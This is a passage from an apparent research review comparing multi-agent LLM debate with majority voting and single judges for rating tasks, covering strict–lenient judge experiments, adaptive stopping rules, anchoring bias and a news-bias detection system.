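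In the dataset most like a rating task, models predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Every method scored between 44% and 54% with Qwen and Llama, and guessing would score 50%. Three GPT-4 agents did little better, scoring 56.1% with a vote and 54.6% after three rounds of debate. The paper is good evidence about questions with known answers, but it provides little evidence about judgement tasks on which the models barely beat chance.

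The way researchers extract answers can affect whether debate beats a vote. With the extraction method used by Du and colleagues, debate beat a vote on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with a clearly marked final answer, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read. The same could happen with a score buried in a paragraph of reasons.

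Choi and colleagues also tested debates that gave correct answers an advantage. In one version, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This requires knowing the answer beforehand, so they also tried using the majority answer as a stand-in, for example by having agents keep any answer that matched it. These versions beat ordinary debate, but the best averaged about 76%, just short of the simple vote.

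### What debate needs to beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They use the same kind of latent-concept model as Estornell and Liu, but their theorem states that a debate's final answer is more likely to be correct than a majority vote on the first answers. They assume that the right concept gives the best chance of a correct answer, that the task fits this concept better than any other, and that no agent rules it out from the start. They also assume that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and that at least one agent's first response comes from the right concept.

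Unlike the urn model, where a correct answer and a wrong answer each add one ball, the model of Hu and colleagues gives correct reasoning an advantage. A response based on the right concept is stronger evidence for that concept than for any rival, so it can draw other agents towards the truth. The two models therefore disagree about whether an agent that reads a good argument and a bad one is more likely to adopt the good one. Debate can raise the average agent's accuracy if agents tend to adopt the better argument, but not if they only count answers.

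The proof has a gap because it treats the first vote as about as accurate as the average agent, apart from a small error that becomes negligible in large groups. For independent agents that are right more than half the time, the difference grows with group size. In the example above, a vote of five beats the average agent by 8 percentage points, and the advantage approaches 40 points as the group grows. The argument also needs accuracy to rise from one round to the next, but the result it relies on compares two different sets of responses within the same round. Even then, one good response may not be enough, because by the same formula several peers with a shared mistake can outweigh it, as Estornell and Liu showed.

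Later work supports the idea that an advantage for correct answers is what matters. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the two theories and also traces the neutral result to a symmetry between each agent's belief and its neighbours'. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer tends to rise if agents weight their peers' answers by confidence and confidence correlates with correctness. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent adds its own critique of the discussion to the count of answers, and belief in the correct answer also tends to rise if training makes this critique favour the truth.

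Some models may have this ability without special training. *When Debate Helps* (2026) tested two small models with the same procedure. Qwen2.5-3B behaved much as the urn model predicts, with little gain over a vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently. The earlier negative results may be partly due to the models researchers used.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this too. Seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when debate replaced a majority vote. The BIG-Bench task is to judge whether statements about sports are plausible. In JudgeBench and LLMBar, the task is to pick the better of two responses, and in TruthfulQA it is to pick the true answer from three.

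| Model | BIG-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 |

Debate helped Gemini on all four datasets and on two others with images. Most of the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error, usually two to four points, but six gains out of six are unlikely to be chance alone. The losses for Qwen and Llama on BIG-Bench are among the largest changes in the table. The vote used only the seven first answers, while the debate could produce dozens more, so a vote with a larger panel might have done as well as debate. These tests also lacked a no-peer control, which matters for the majority-vote comparisons in the later section on unstable answers.

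Hu and colleagues also ran the adversarial design of Liang and colleagues, in which agents argue opposite sides before a judge. With Gemini, this design scored below a single judge on four of five datasets, including LLMBar (73.9% against 76.7%). They suspect that it does harm by giving the wrong side an equal chance to persuade the judge. If so, it works against the advantage that debate needs, because an agent assigned the worse answer will defend it as well as it can. They also tried removing similar responses between rounds, as Estornell and Liu recommend, and saw no consistent improvement.

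### Stopping when the judgements are stable

A debate with a fixed number of rounds may end too early or waste money after the agents have settled. Hu and colleagues propose a statistical rule for when to stop. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges got each question right. The counts vary widely at first, but by the second round on JudgeBench most are near 0 or 7, so the judges tend to be right or wrong together.

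The researchers fit a curve to these counts with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions. A beta-binomial distribution describes the number of successes in a group when the chance of success itself varies, and using two of them allows for one peak of mostly wrong judgements and another of mostly right ones. The fit gives an estimated distribution of the judges' accuracy, $\psi$, in round $t$. If $F_t(\psi)$ is the share of that distribution at or below $\psi$, the change since the previous round is

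$$D_t=\max_{0\le\psi\le1}\left|F_t(\psi)-F_{t-1}(\psi)\right|.$$

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. The debate stops when $D_t$ stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, because the value can rise again after one low round. For Gemini on one image dataset, it dropped below 0.05 by the third round, rose, and stayed low only from the sixth.

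The rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds instead of ten, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten. For Gemini on JudgeBench, the debate stopped after four rounds with a threshold of 0.20 and after six with 0.05, but did not stop within ten rounds with 0.01.

A limit of three rounds did almost as well as the adaptive rule. Gemini's accuracy with the adaptive rule was at most 0.6 points higher than with three rounds on any of the six datasets, and the adaptive rule used four to eight rounds. Hu and colleagues' description of the rule as using fewer rounds is true only in comparison with the ten-round maximum.

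The larger problem for raters is that the rule counts correct judges, so it needs questions with known answers. It also sets one stopping point for the whole dataset. A research team could use a labelled sample to choose the number of rounds for new texts, or track the distribution of scores instead of correct answers. With either method, seven judges that settle on the same mistake will still pass the test.

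### Voting and consensus as decision rules

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for turning a discussion among three agents into one answer. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then voted on one another's final answers. Under the consensus rules, each agent replied to the previous message and stated whether it agreed, and the discussion ended when a majority, two thirds or all of the agents agreed, depending on the rule.

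With Llama 3 8B, consensus was better on knowledge questions by an average of 2.8 points, and voting was better on reasoning questions by 13.2. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches factual errors because several agents have to accept each claim, while voting lets agents explore different lines of reasoning. The individual datasets and the larger Llama 3 70B make the pattern look less general. These are the average scores, without one voting rule that usually failed to produce a decision:

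| Dataset | Type | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

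Voting's advantage over consensus on reasoning tasks came mostly from murder mysteries (MuSR), where it led by 26.4 points. That lead disappeared with the larger model. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the smaller model had failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The only large remaining gap is on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions. Consensus did better on the unanswerable questions and much worse on the rest.

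The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from that of discussion length, because voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus only 1.42. On MMLU, 80% of the discussions under the majority-consensus rule ended in the first round, usually before much debate was possible. In a rating task, the first speaker's score might stand because the others accepted it. The failed voting rule also suggests that agents agree readily. It let them approve as many answers as they liked, and they approved so many that 59% of the MMLU discussions ended without a decision.

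On StrategyQA, adding rounds of discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, while adding agents slightly raised it. A vote is useful because the agents' answers are independent, and two changes that protect this independence also raised accuracy. Having every agent draft an answer before reading the others' raised it by 3.3 points on average, and letting agents see one another's answers but not exchange messages raised it by 7.4 points.

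### When the answer is a point on a scale

These theories are about choosing the correct option, so they apply only partly to a score from 1 to 5. If models usually give a 4 to essays that human raters give a 3, a larger panel will not remove that shared leniency, and neither will a debate in which agents just average one another's scores.

In the DeGroot model, a debate preserves the panel's average if and only if every agent's first score has equal influence on the final rating. The debate then takes more computation than averaging the first scores and gives the same rating. With unequal influence, as in the example at the start of this section, it gives a weighted average, which may be better or worse. Suppose the strict and lenient agents are both right on average and make independent errors of equal variance. The plain average has 0.50 times the error variance of one agent. The debated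 rating, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, has 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 times that variance, so the discussion loses some of the benefit of having two agents. It would beat the plain average only if the lenient agent's error variance were more than about 1.9 times the strict agent's, and the model gives no reason to expect the more stubborn agent to be more accurate.

Discussion can do more than averaging if an agent points out something the others missed. A loaded phrase in a news report or a contradiction in an essay gives another agent a reason to change its score, as a correct step in a math problem would. But two agents may notice the same phrases and still disagree about whether the article deserves a 2 or a 4. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of one best way to understand a task may weaken when the task is ambiguous. Then there may be no mistake for the discussion to correct,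 and the final score will depend on which agent changes its score to match the other's.

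## A strict judge and a lenient judge scoring essays and summaries

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song and colleagues tested a rating debate between two copies of a model, one acting as a strict judge and the other as a lenient judge. The debated ratings were further from the human scores than a single judge's ratings, even though one judge should notice the weaknesses and the other the strengths. The debated ratings also ended up much closer to the strict judge's scores than to the lenient judge's.

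The texts were 600 Korean essays and 700 machine-written summaries of English news articles. Two trained graders had scored each essay for content, organization and expression. The summaries came from SummEval, a dataset in which three people rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The model judges scored each criterion from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and the reference rating was the mean of the human scores.

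The essay graders scored content out of 25 and the other two criteria out of 10. The researchers converted these scores proportionally to a 1-to-5 scale, so 6 out of 10 became a 3. In the models' rubric, 3 meant "average", but a grader's 6 out of 10 may not have meant that. Any claim that a model scores essays too low therefore depends partly on the conversion. The conversion does not affect the order in which a model ranks the essays.

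Six models served as judges: GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion). All ran at temperature 0. In the main experiment, the same model played both the strict judge and the lenient judge.

### Six ways to score a text

The baseline is a single judge with no role, which scores the text once. The strict-only and lenient-only conditions add a role prompt to this setup, so they show the effect of the role without discussion. On essays, the strict prompt tells the judge to assume that the essay has flaws, to give a 3 or lower unless it finds specific evidence of quality, and to consider a 1 or 2 for a major flaw. The lenient prompt tells the judge to give at least a 3 unless there is an obvious flaw, and to consider a 4 for an essay with some weaknesses.

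In the other three conditions, two agents score the text and then debate, revising their scores over four rounds. The final rating is the mean of their last scores, whether or not they agree. In the neutral pair, both agents have the same balanced prompt, which isolates the effect of discussion. The strict–lenient pair adds the opposed roles. The last condition keeps those roles but hides each agent's numbers from the other, to test whether seeing them distorts the ratings.

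The table gives averages over the six models. The human mean was 3.49 for essays and 4.29 for summaries.

| Condition | Essay RMSE | Essay ρ | Essay mean | Summary RMSE | Summary ρ | Summary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.94 |
| Strict only | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.67 |
| Lenient only | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.57 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 4.23 |
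| Neutral pair | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.96 |
| Strict with lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.83 |
| Strict with lenient, numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.67 |

The single judge beat all three kinds of debate on both measures and both tasks, although its RMSE on summaries was not significantly lower than the neutral pair's (p = 0.32). The strict–lenient pair scored each text ten times in all, yet its RMSE on essays was 45% higher than that of a judge that scored each essay once.

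### Wrong level and wrong order

Song and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the opposed roles and little of it to the discussion itself. The essay results support this for RMSE: the strict prompt alone raised it from 0.644 to 0.973, while discussion between neutral agents raised it only to 0.733.

The strict prompt hardly affected the order of the essays (ρ went from 0.504 to 0.499, p = 0.54). Neutral discussion lowered ρ to 0.451, about two thirds of the total drop to 0.424 with the strict–lenient pair. On summaries, neutral discussion accounted for much less of the drop, 0.011 out of 0.049. Most of the loss on essays came from the two smaller Gemma models, with ρ falling from 0.554 to 0.397 for the 12-billion-parameter one.

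Scores that are too high or too low overall are much easier to fix than scores that put essays in the wrong order. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1000, without assigning strict or lenient roles. The models' average severity differed by up to 219 points, yet their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Adjusting a model's scores against 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that such an adjustment could remove, but the models still disagreed about particular essays.

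These differences in severity are large even compared with the effect of a role prompt. Telling a model to be strict lowered the average Korean essay score by 0.61 points, about 15% of the range from 1 to 5, while the spread among Sunkavalli's models was 22% of their range. A "neutral" judge therefore has its own severity, and upgrading the model can change it. One upgrade shifted the scores by 133 points.

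The lenient judge's results also look like an overall shift in scores. It had a lower RMSE than the single judge on both tasks but ranked the texts less well. Song and colleagues suspect that the lower RMSE is an artifact of calibration. The single judges scored below the human mean on average, so almost any prompt that raised their scores would have brought them closer to it. Adding a constant to the single judge's scores would have done the same without changing the ranking.

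The single-judge prompt for summaries described the model as a "strict and consistent evaluator", but the essay prompt did not. Song and colleagues point out that this wording probably handicapped the single judge on summaries, which makes its win over the strict–lenient pair more convincing. By the same reasoning, the wording exaggerates the lenient judge's advantage over the single judge.

### Why the rating ended up near the strict judge

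On essays, the strict judge working alone averaged 0.754 points below the human mean, and the lenient judge averaged 0.086 above it. The midpoint of these two averages is 0.334 below the human mean, but the rating after the debate was 0.589 below, closer to the strict judge's average. On summaries, the midpoint was 0.335 below the human mean and the rating after the debate was 0.454 below. Song and colleagues describe this as the dominance of the strict stance. In the weighted-average model from the previous section, the strict judge's first scores would have about 80% of the weight on essays and 71% on summaries.

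They also conclude that the lenient prompt had about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but this comparison measures both effects from the human mean. The single judge is a better baseline because it shows how the same models score without a role. Compared with the single judge, the strict prompt lowered essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23. On summaries, the effects were nearly equal, with a drop of 0.26 and a rise of 0.29, though the "strict" cue in the summary baseline probably makes the drop too small and the rise too large. So the lenient prompt clearly changed the scores, and much of the change disappeared during the discussion.

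The wording of the revision prompts may be one reason. Under the essay prompts, the lenient judge must lower any score it gave without evidence, while the strict judge only "may" raise a score that was too harsh. Under the summary prompts, both judges must correct their excesses. The debate went 0.119 points beyond the midpoint on summaries, compared with 0.255 on essays. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

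Flaws may also be easier to demonstrate than strengths. A strict judge can point to a spelling mistake or a missing conclusion, and the lenient judge's instructions require it to accept real flaws. A lenient judge can't as easily point to the absence of serious problems. The experiment did not test either explanation. It also had no control in which the lenient judge reconsidered its scores without reading another judge, so the instruction to lower unsupported scores might have caused some of the drop by itself.

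### Fast agreement on a low score

The judges often agreed almost at once. When Qwen3.5-9B played both roles on essays, the gap between the two judges' scores fell from 1.00 point to 0.09 after one exchange and stayed close to zero after that. The table shows each model's RMSE on essays and the final gap between its strict and lenient judges.

| Model | Single judge | Neutral pair | Strict with lenient | Final strict–lenient gap |
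|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.599 | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 | 1.035 | 0.922 | 0.170 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.526 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.640 | 0.814 | 1.077 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.938 | 0.864 | 1.281 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.518 | 0.537 | 1.207 | 0.213 |

The Qwen3.5-27B judges finished 0.002 points apart and had the largest error. Their mean score was already low at 2.76 before the debate, and it fell to 2.32, more than a point below the human mean. The mean score of the GPT-4o-mini judges fell from 3.08 to 2.45. The Gemma 4B judges never came close to agreeing, and their error was among the smallest.

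Agreement between the judges wasn't necessarily a bad sign either. The two Gemma 27B judges also converged, but their mean stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, close to the human mean of 3.49. The strict–lenient debate did not detectably increase RMSE on essays for this model or Gemma 4B. The strict judge's dominance is therefore an average over models that behaved quite differently. The significance tests treat the six models as fixed, so the overall p-value (below 0.0001) can't be used to predict how a seventh model would behave.

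Discussion between neutral agents helped some models. Qwen3.5-27B's RMSE fell from 0.938 to 0.864 on essays and from 0.799 to 0.734 on summaries, and its rankings also improved slightly. Across all models and tasks, the neutral pair had a lower RMSE than the single judge in 5 of 12 cases. The neutral pair's poor average on essays is largely due to Gemma 12B. Without that model, the average RMSE would be 0.645 for the single judge and 0.672 for the neutral pair.

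Using two different models did not solve the problem of opposed roles. Song and colleagues paired Gemma 27B with Qwen3.5-9B and tried each model in each role. RMSE on essays was 0.746 with Gemma as the strict judge and 1.143 with Qwen as the strict judge, which was worse than the 1.055 for Qwen's strict judge alone. Gemma was the more accurate single judge, but as the lenient partner it failed to correct Qwen's low scores. None of the four mixed pairings they tested beat Gemma 27B alone.

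Some debates ended with a larger error than the strict judge had alone. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini's RMSE was 1.587 as a strict judge and 1.664 after the strict–lenient debate. Averaging the two judges' first scores could cause this increase only if the lenient judge's error was larger still. The agents may therefore have moved outside the range of their first scores, as some did in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*.

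### Do the shared numbers cause the problem?

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's or model's estimate to move towards a number they have just seen. Song and colleagues treated it as the main alternative explanation, in which the judges may have been reacting more to each other's scores than to their reasons.

Single judges seem open to this kind of influence. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving an earlier score. The earlier score was random but always below 4, the pass mark. Seven models gave lower ratings when they saw the note. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but below 0.1 for two of the seven.

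In a follow-up test with GPT-4.1 on one summary, neither warning the model to ignore the earlier score nor telling it to reason step by step reduced the drop. The size of the earlier score affected the rating of that summary, but GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing about the same rating whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note also described the text as a revision, so the model may have been reacting partly to learning that a previous attempt had failed.

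In its simplest form, anchoring in a debate would raise the strict judge's score and lower the lenient judge's. That could explain why the scores converge, but not why they end up low. Low scores might anchor judges more strongly than high ones, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only scores below the pass mark, so we can't tell from their experiment.

To test anchoring directly, Song and colleagues removed the scores from the messages between judges and replaced every number in the written reasons with a placeholder. RMSE rose from 0.935 to 1.040 on essays and from 0.813 to 0.994 on summaries, and the rankings got worse on both tasks. If the visible scores had been causing the error, hiding them should have reduced it. The average final gap between the judges also more than doubled, from 0.176 to 0.385 on essays and from 0.076 to 0.224 on summaries. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B had slightly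 lower errors on essays when the numbers were hidden, but both were still far less accurate than as single judges.

Song and colleagues infer that the scores helped the judges coordinate. The scores may also have kept the ratings from falling further. With the scores hidden, the average rating dropped to about what the strict judge gave alone (2.77 against 2.73 on essays, and 3.67 for both on summaries). A lenient judge might describe several weaknesses and still give a 4. If the strict judge reads the weaknesses but not the 4, it has less reason to raise its own score.

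The result suggests that seeing each other's scores wasn't the main cause of the judges' low ratings, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. The researchers hid only the other judge's scores, so each judge could still anchor on its own. A judge could also infer the hidden score from its partner's reasons. The essay rubric defines a 2 by its "major flaws", so a judge that reads this phrase can easily guess the score.

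### Averaging the two judges without discussion

The fairest comparison for the strict–lenient debate would be an independent panel of the same two judges. Song and colleagues report the mean score for this panel but not its RMSE. Their other results do put an upper limit on it, because the RMSE of an average of two sets of scores can't exceed the average of their RMSEs. If $s$ and $l$ are the strict and lenient scores for the same texts,

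$$\mathrm{RMSE}\!\left(\frac{s+l}{2}\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(s)+\mathrm{RMSE}(l)}{2}.$$

For essays, the plain average's error is at most (0.973 + 0.582)/2, or about 0.778, compared with 0.935 after the debate. For summaries, the limit is 0.691, compared with 0.813. The plain average would therefore have beaten the debate by at least 0.15 on essays and 0.12 on summaries, while scoring each text twice instead of ten times. The real advantage is probably larger, because the average's error reaches the limit only if one judge's errors are an exact positive multiple of the other's.

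The limits are above the single judge's RMSE (0.644 and 0.682), so they don't show whether the panel would have beaten the single judge. They also don't show how well the panel would have ranked the texts. But the four rounds of discussion did increase the RMSE of these two judges' average.

### Other tasks and other roles

Strict and lenient prompts may do less harm when there is a definite answer to check. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a question, the correct answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. Six role prompts, including a strict and a lenient one, changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points when it answered in a single word. Weaker models were less stable, with the lenient prompt lowering Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points and the strict prompt lowering Phi-4-mini's by 11.9 points when it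 reasoned at length. An essay has no answer key that separates a 3 from a 4, so a role prompt can change the score more easily.

A system can also use opposed roles without letting the opponents set the score. In *MADRAG*, an essay-scoring system by Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), an advocate describes an essay's strengths, a skeptic describes its weaknesses, and a separate judge gives the only score. The judge also sees similar essays with their human scores, ideally one for each score on the scale. The researchers measured how often the system came within a point of the human score when that score was the lowest or highest possible. On the larger of two essay sets, the system did so 42.4% of the time with only a separate judge for each criterion. Adding the debate raised this to 57.5%, adding the scored examples instead raised it to 75.3%, and adding both raised it to 79.5%.

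The scored examples contributed more than the debate, which fits the evidence that the problem is often how strictly or leniently a judge scores overall. On the smaller set, which had only 67 such cases, the debate without examples lowered the figure from 75.9% to 63.8%. Keramati and colleagues ran each version once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

In most of its worst errors, *MADRAG* also scored essays too low. The researchers examined 173 cases in which the human raters roughly agreed and the system missed their average by more than a point. The system scored too low in 146 of them. The researchers attributed 50 of these low scores to the judge adopting the debate's framing of the essay, and 46 to placeholders for names and dates, which the system had mistaken for the student's errors. The skeptic always speaks after the advocate, which may give criticism an extra advantage.

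Another option is to let the critic argue in either direction. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) had five Qwen 2.5 72B agents score essays from 1 to 6. One proposed a score, two supplied evidence and linked it to the rubric, a fourth could argue for a higher or lower score or agree, and the last gave the final score. At first, the system matched the human score on 20 of 72 essays. In the debates that went wrong, the agents had often argued about scores without tying their arguments to the rubric. The researchers then required the agents to cite the rubric's criteria explicitly and stopped the two evidence agents from proposing scores, and the number of matches rose to 29. They used the same 72 essays to find the problem and test the fix, so the gain may be smaller on new essays.

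Song and colleagues tested one pair of roles and one set of prompts, using models well behind the frontier. Larger models might defend a justified high score better, or they might be swayed even more easily by a well-argued criticism. The debate in *CLIN* used stronger models but had no strict or lenient roles, so it doesn't show whether such models would resist a strict partner.

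## Rating news and encyclopedia text as neutral or biased

A judge can't rate neutrality without some definition of it, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about what a neutral text would look like. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a definition that researchers can test by surveying people on each side of a controversy about whether a text fairly represents their view, among others. The most neutral text is the one that equal shares of both sides approve, with that share as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

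A text can be neutral even if its readers disagree with it and with one another. Stray took this idea from Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately and as fully as the context allows.

Stray and colleagues later put the definition into mathematical form for their survey of AI responses. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' average approval of a response $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidates are the responses on the Pareto frontier $P$, meaning that no other response gets more approval from one side without losing some from the other. The neutral response is

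$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in P}\,|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|.$$

Without the frontier, a refusal that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 approval from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. When the researchers told it to give each side one short paragraph, the figures were 0.69 and 0.68.

However, approval doesn't measure neutrality alone. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for a conservative one, which Stray and colleagues attribute to people disliking any inclusion of the other side. Someone also has to decide which positions are too marginal to include. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more broadly that AI systems can only approximate neutrality.

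Some definitions of bias don't require a survey. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a model reads a chatbot's replies to two mirrored requests on the same topic, one from each side, and judges whether the chatbot treated them even-handedly. It also rates how far each reply refuses or hedges. This method suits chatbots because they can answer both requests, but a news article has no mirrored version to compare it with.

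### The BABE labels

Researchers who test bias detectors on news often use simpler labels. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) built the BABE dataset for *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* by collecting 3,700 sentences from 14 US news outlets and having master's students mark each one as biased or non-biased. The students, whom the paper calls experts, had training and at least six months' experience in the field. Five students labelled every sentence, and three others labelled 1,700 of them. At first they met weekly to discuss their labels, which they submitted before each meeting so that they could not influence one another.

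The label in the dataset is the majority's. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39 among the eight students and 0.40 among the five, although this was well above the 0.21 for crowd workers on the same 1,700 sentences. The crowd workers were also quicker to see bias. They called 60% of those sentences biased, and the students called 44% biased. (Agreement can be higher with a different standard. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts reached an alpha of 0.72 on neutrality in the test set.)

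BABE's labels are about word choice, and the students saw each sentence on its own. An article of only "non-biased" sentences could still leave out one side of a dispute, and readers on that side would be unlikely to call it fair. A system that does well on BABE is therefore good at finding loaded wording, which is only part of neutrality as Stray defines it.

### MABPD: three agents and a burden of proof

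Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, built a system that labels news text as biased or neutral without any training on labelled examples. Three agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, read the text separately:

- The bias agent looks for loaded or slanted wording.
- The evidence agent collects biased phrases and unsupported claims. It has a list of 793 loaded terms, and another list of 234 ordinary terms, such as "interest rate", that it must not flag.
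- The framing agent looks for ideological lean, us-versus-them language and 12 types of framing.

One of the paper's invented examples is a sentence about corporations that "hoard" profits under a tax system "rigged in their favor". The bias agent picked out the two loaded verbs, the evidence agent flagged the claim about rigging as unsupported, and the framing agent found a progressive lean.

A program combines the agents' findings into a score. It labels clearly neutral and clearly biased texts at once and sends the rest to what Joshi and colleagues call Structured Argument Debate. There, each agent submits a claim (biased, neutral or uncertain), up to five quotations from the text, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a likely counterargument. The program then gives agent $i$ the weight

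$$w_i=r_i\,c_i\,f_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the weight of its role, $c_i$ its confidence after some adjustment, and $f_i$ an evidence factor. The role weight is 0.50 for the bias agent and 0.25 for each of the others. The evidence factor depends on the claim and on the number of quotations:

| Quotations | Factor for "biased" | Factor for "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
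| 3 or more | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula gives no weight to a claim of bias without a quotation, but a claim of neutrality without one keeps 60% of its weight. Joshi and colleagues compare this to the burden of proof in a courtroom. They argue that finding no sign of bias after a thorough search is some evidence of neutrality. This is reasonable if the search was thorough, but the formula doesn't measure whether it was.

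The text counts as biased if the "biased" claims hold at least half of the total weight. In the paper's worked example, the bias agent claims bias with a confidence of 0.80 and three quotations, and the evidence agent does so with 0.70 and two quotations. The framing agent claims neutrality with 0.60 and one quotation. The weights are

- bias agent: 0.50 × 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.400
- evidence agent: 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.149
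- framing agent: 0.25 × 0.60 × 1.0 = 0.150

The "biased" share is (0.400 + 0.149) / 0.699 = 0.785, so the verdict is "biased".

A plain majority vote would have given the same verdict, two to one. The formula can change the verdict when the agents split differently. Suppose the bias agent claims bias with two quotations, the other two agents claim neutrality with none, and all three have a confidence of 0.80. The bias agent's weight is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.34, and the other two have weights of 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.12 each. The "biased" share is 0.34 / 0.58 = 0.59, so the text is rated biased even though two of the three agents called it neutral. If the bias agent had found no quotations, its weight would have been zero and the text would have been rated neutral.

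A verifier then checks the verdict and sometimes queries the language model again. It can change "biased" to "neutral" but not "neutral" to "biased".

### What the debate module added

Joshi and colleagues tested the system on an expanded version of BABE with 4,121 sentences, 55.8% of them biased. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are biased) with recall (the share of biased sentences that the system flags):

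$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias agent alone | 90.1 | 54.0 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| Three agents, no debate module | 93.1 | 65.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Full system | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 84.7 |

The full system, which had no training on the task, scored a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 83.4 on the 1,000 sentences set aside for testing. MAGPIE, the best published system trained on labelled data, scored only slightly higher, at 84.1.

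The differences in F1 somewhat overstate the gains. Because more than half of the sentences are biased, a program that called every sentence biased would have an accuracy of only 55.8% but an F1 of 71.6, higher than the bias agent's 67.6. The single agent's F1 is much lower because it is cautious about calling sentences biased. The debate module adds 6.6 points of accuracy, compared with 9.3 points of F1.

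With the debate module, the system found 451 more of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 176 more of the neutral ones, so about 72% of the additional flags were correct. Only 32% of the sentences that the version without debate had called neutral were in fact biased, so the module did much better than flagging more of those sentences at random would have.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that "structured deliberation" drives the performance, but their experiment can't show that. The debate has a single round, in which each agent submits one claim. No agent revises its claim after reading another's reasons, and a formula weighs the claims, though a model arbitrates in some unresolved cases. As this report uses the terms, this is much closer to an independent panel with a weighted vote than to multi-agent debate.

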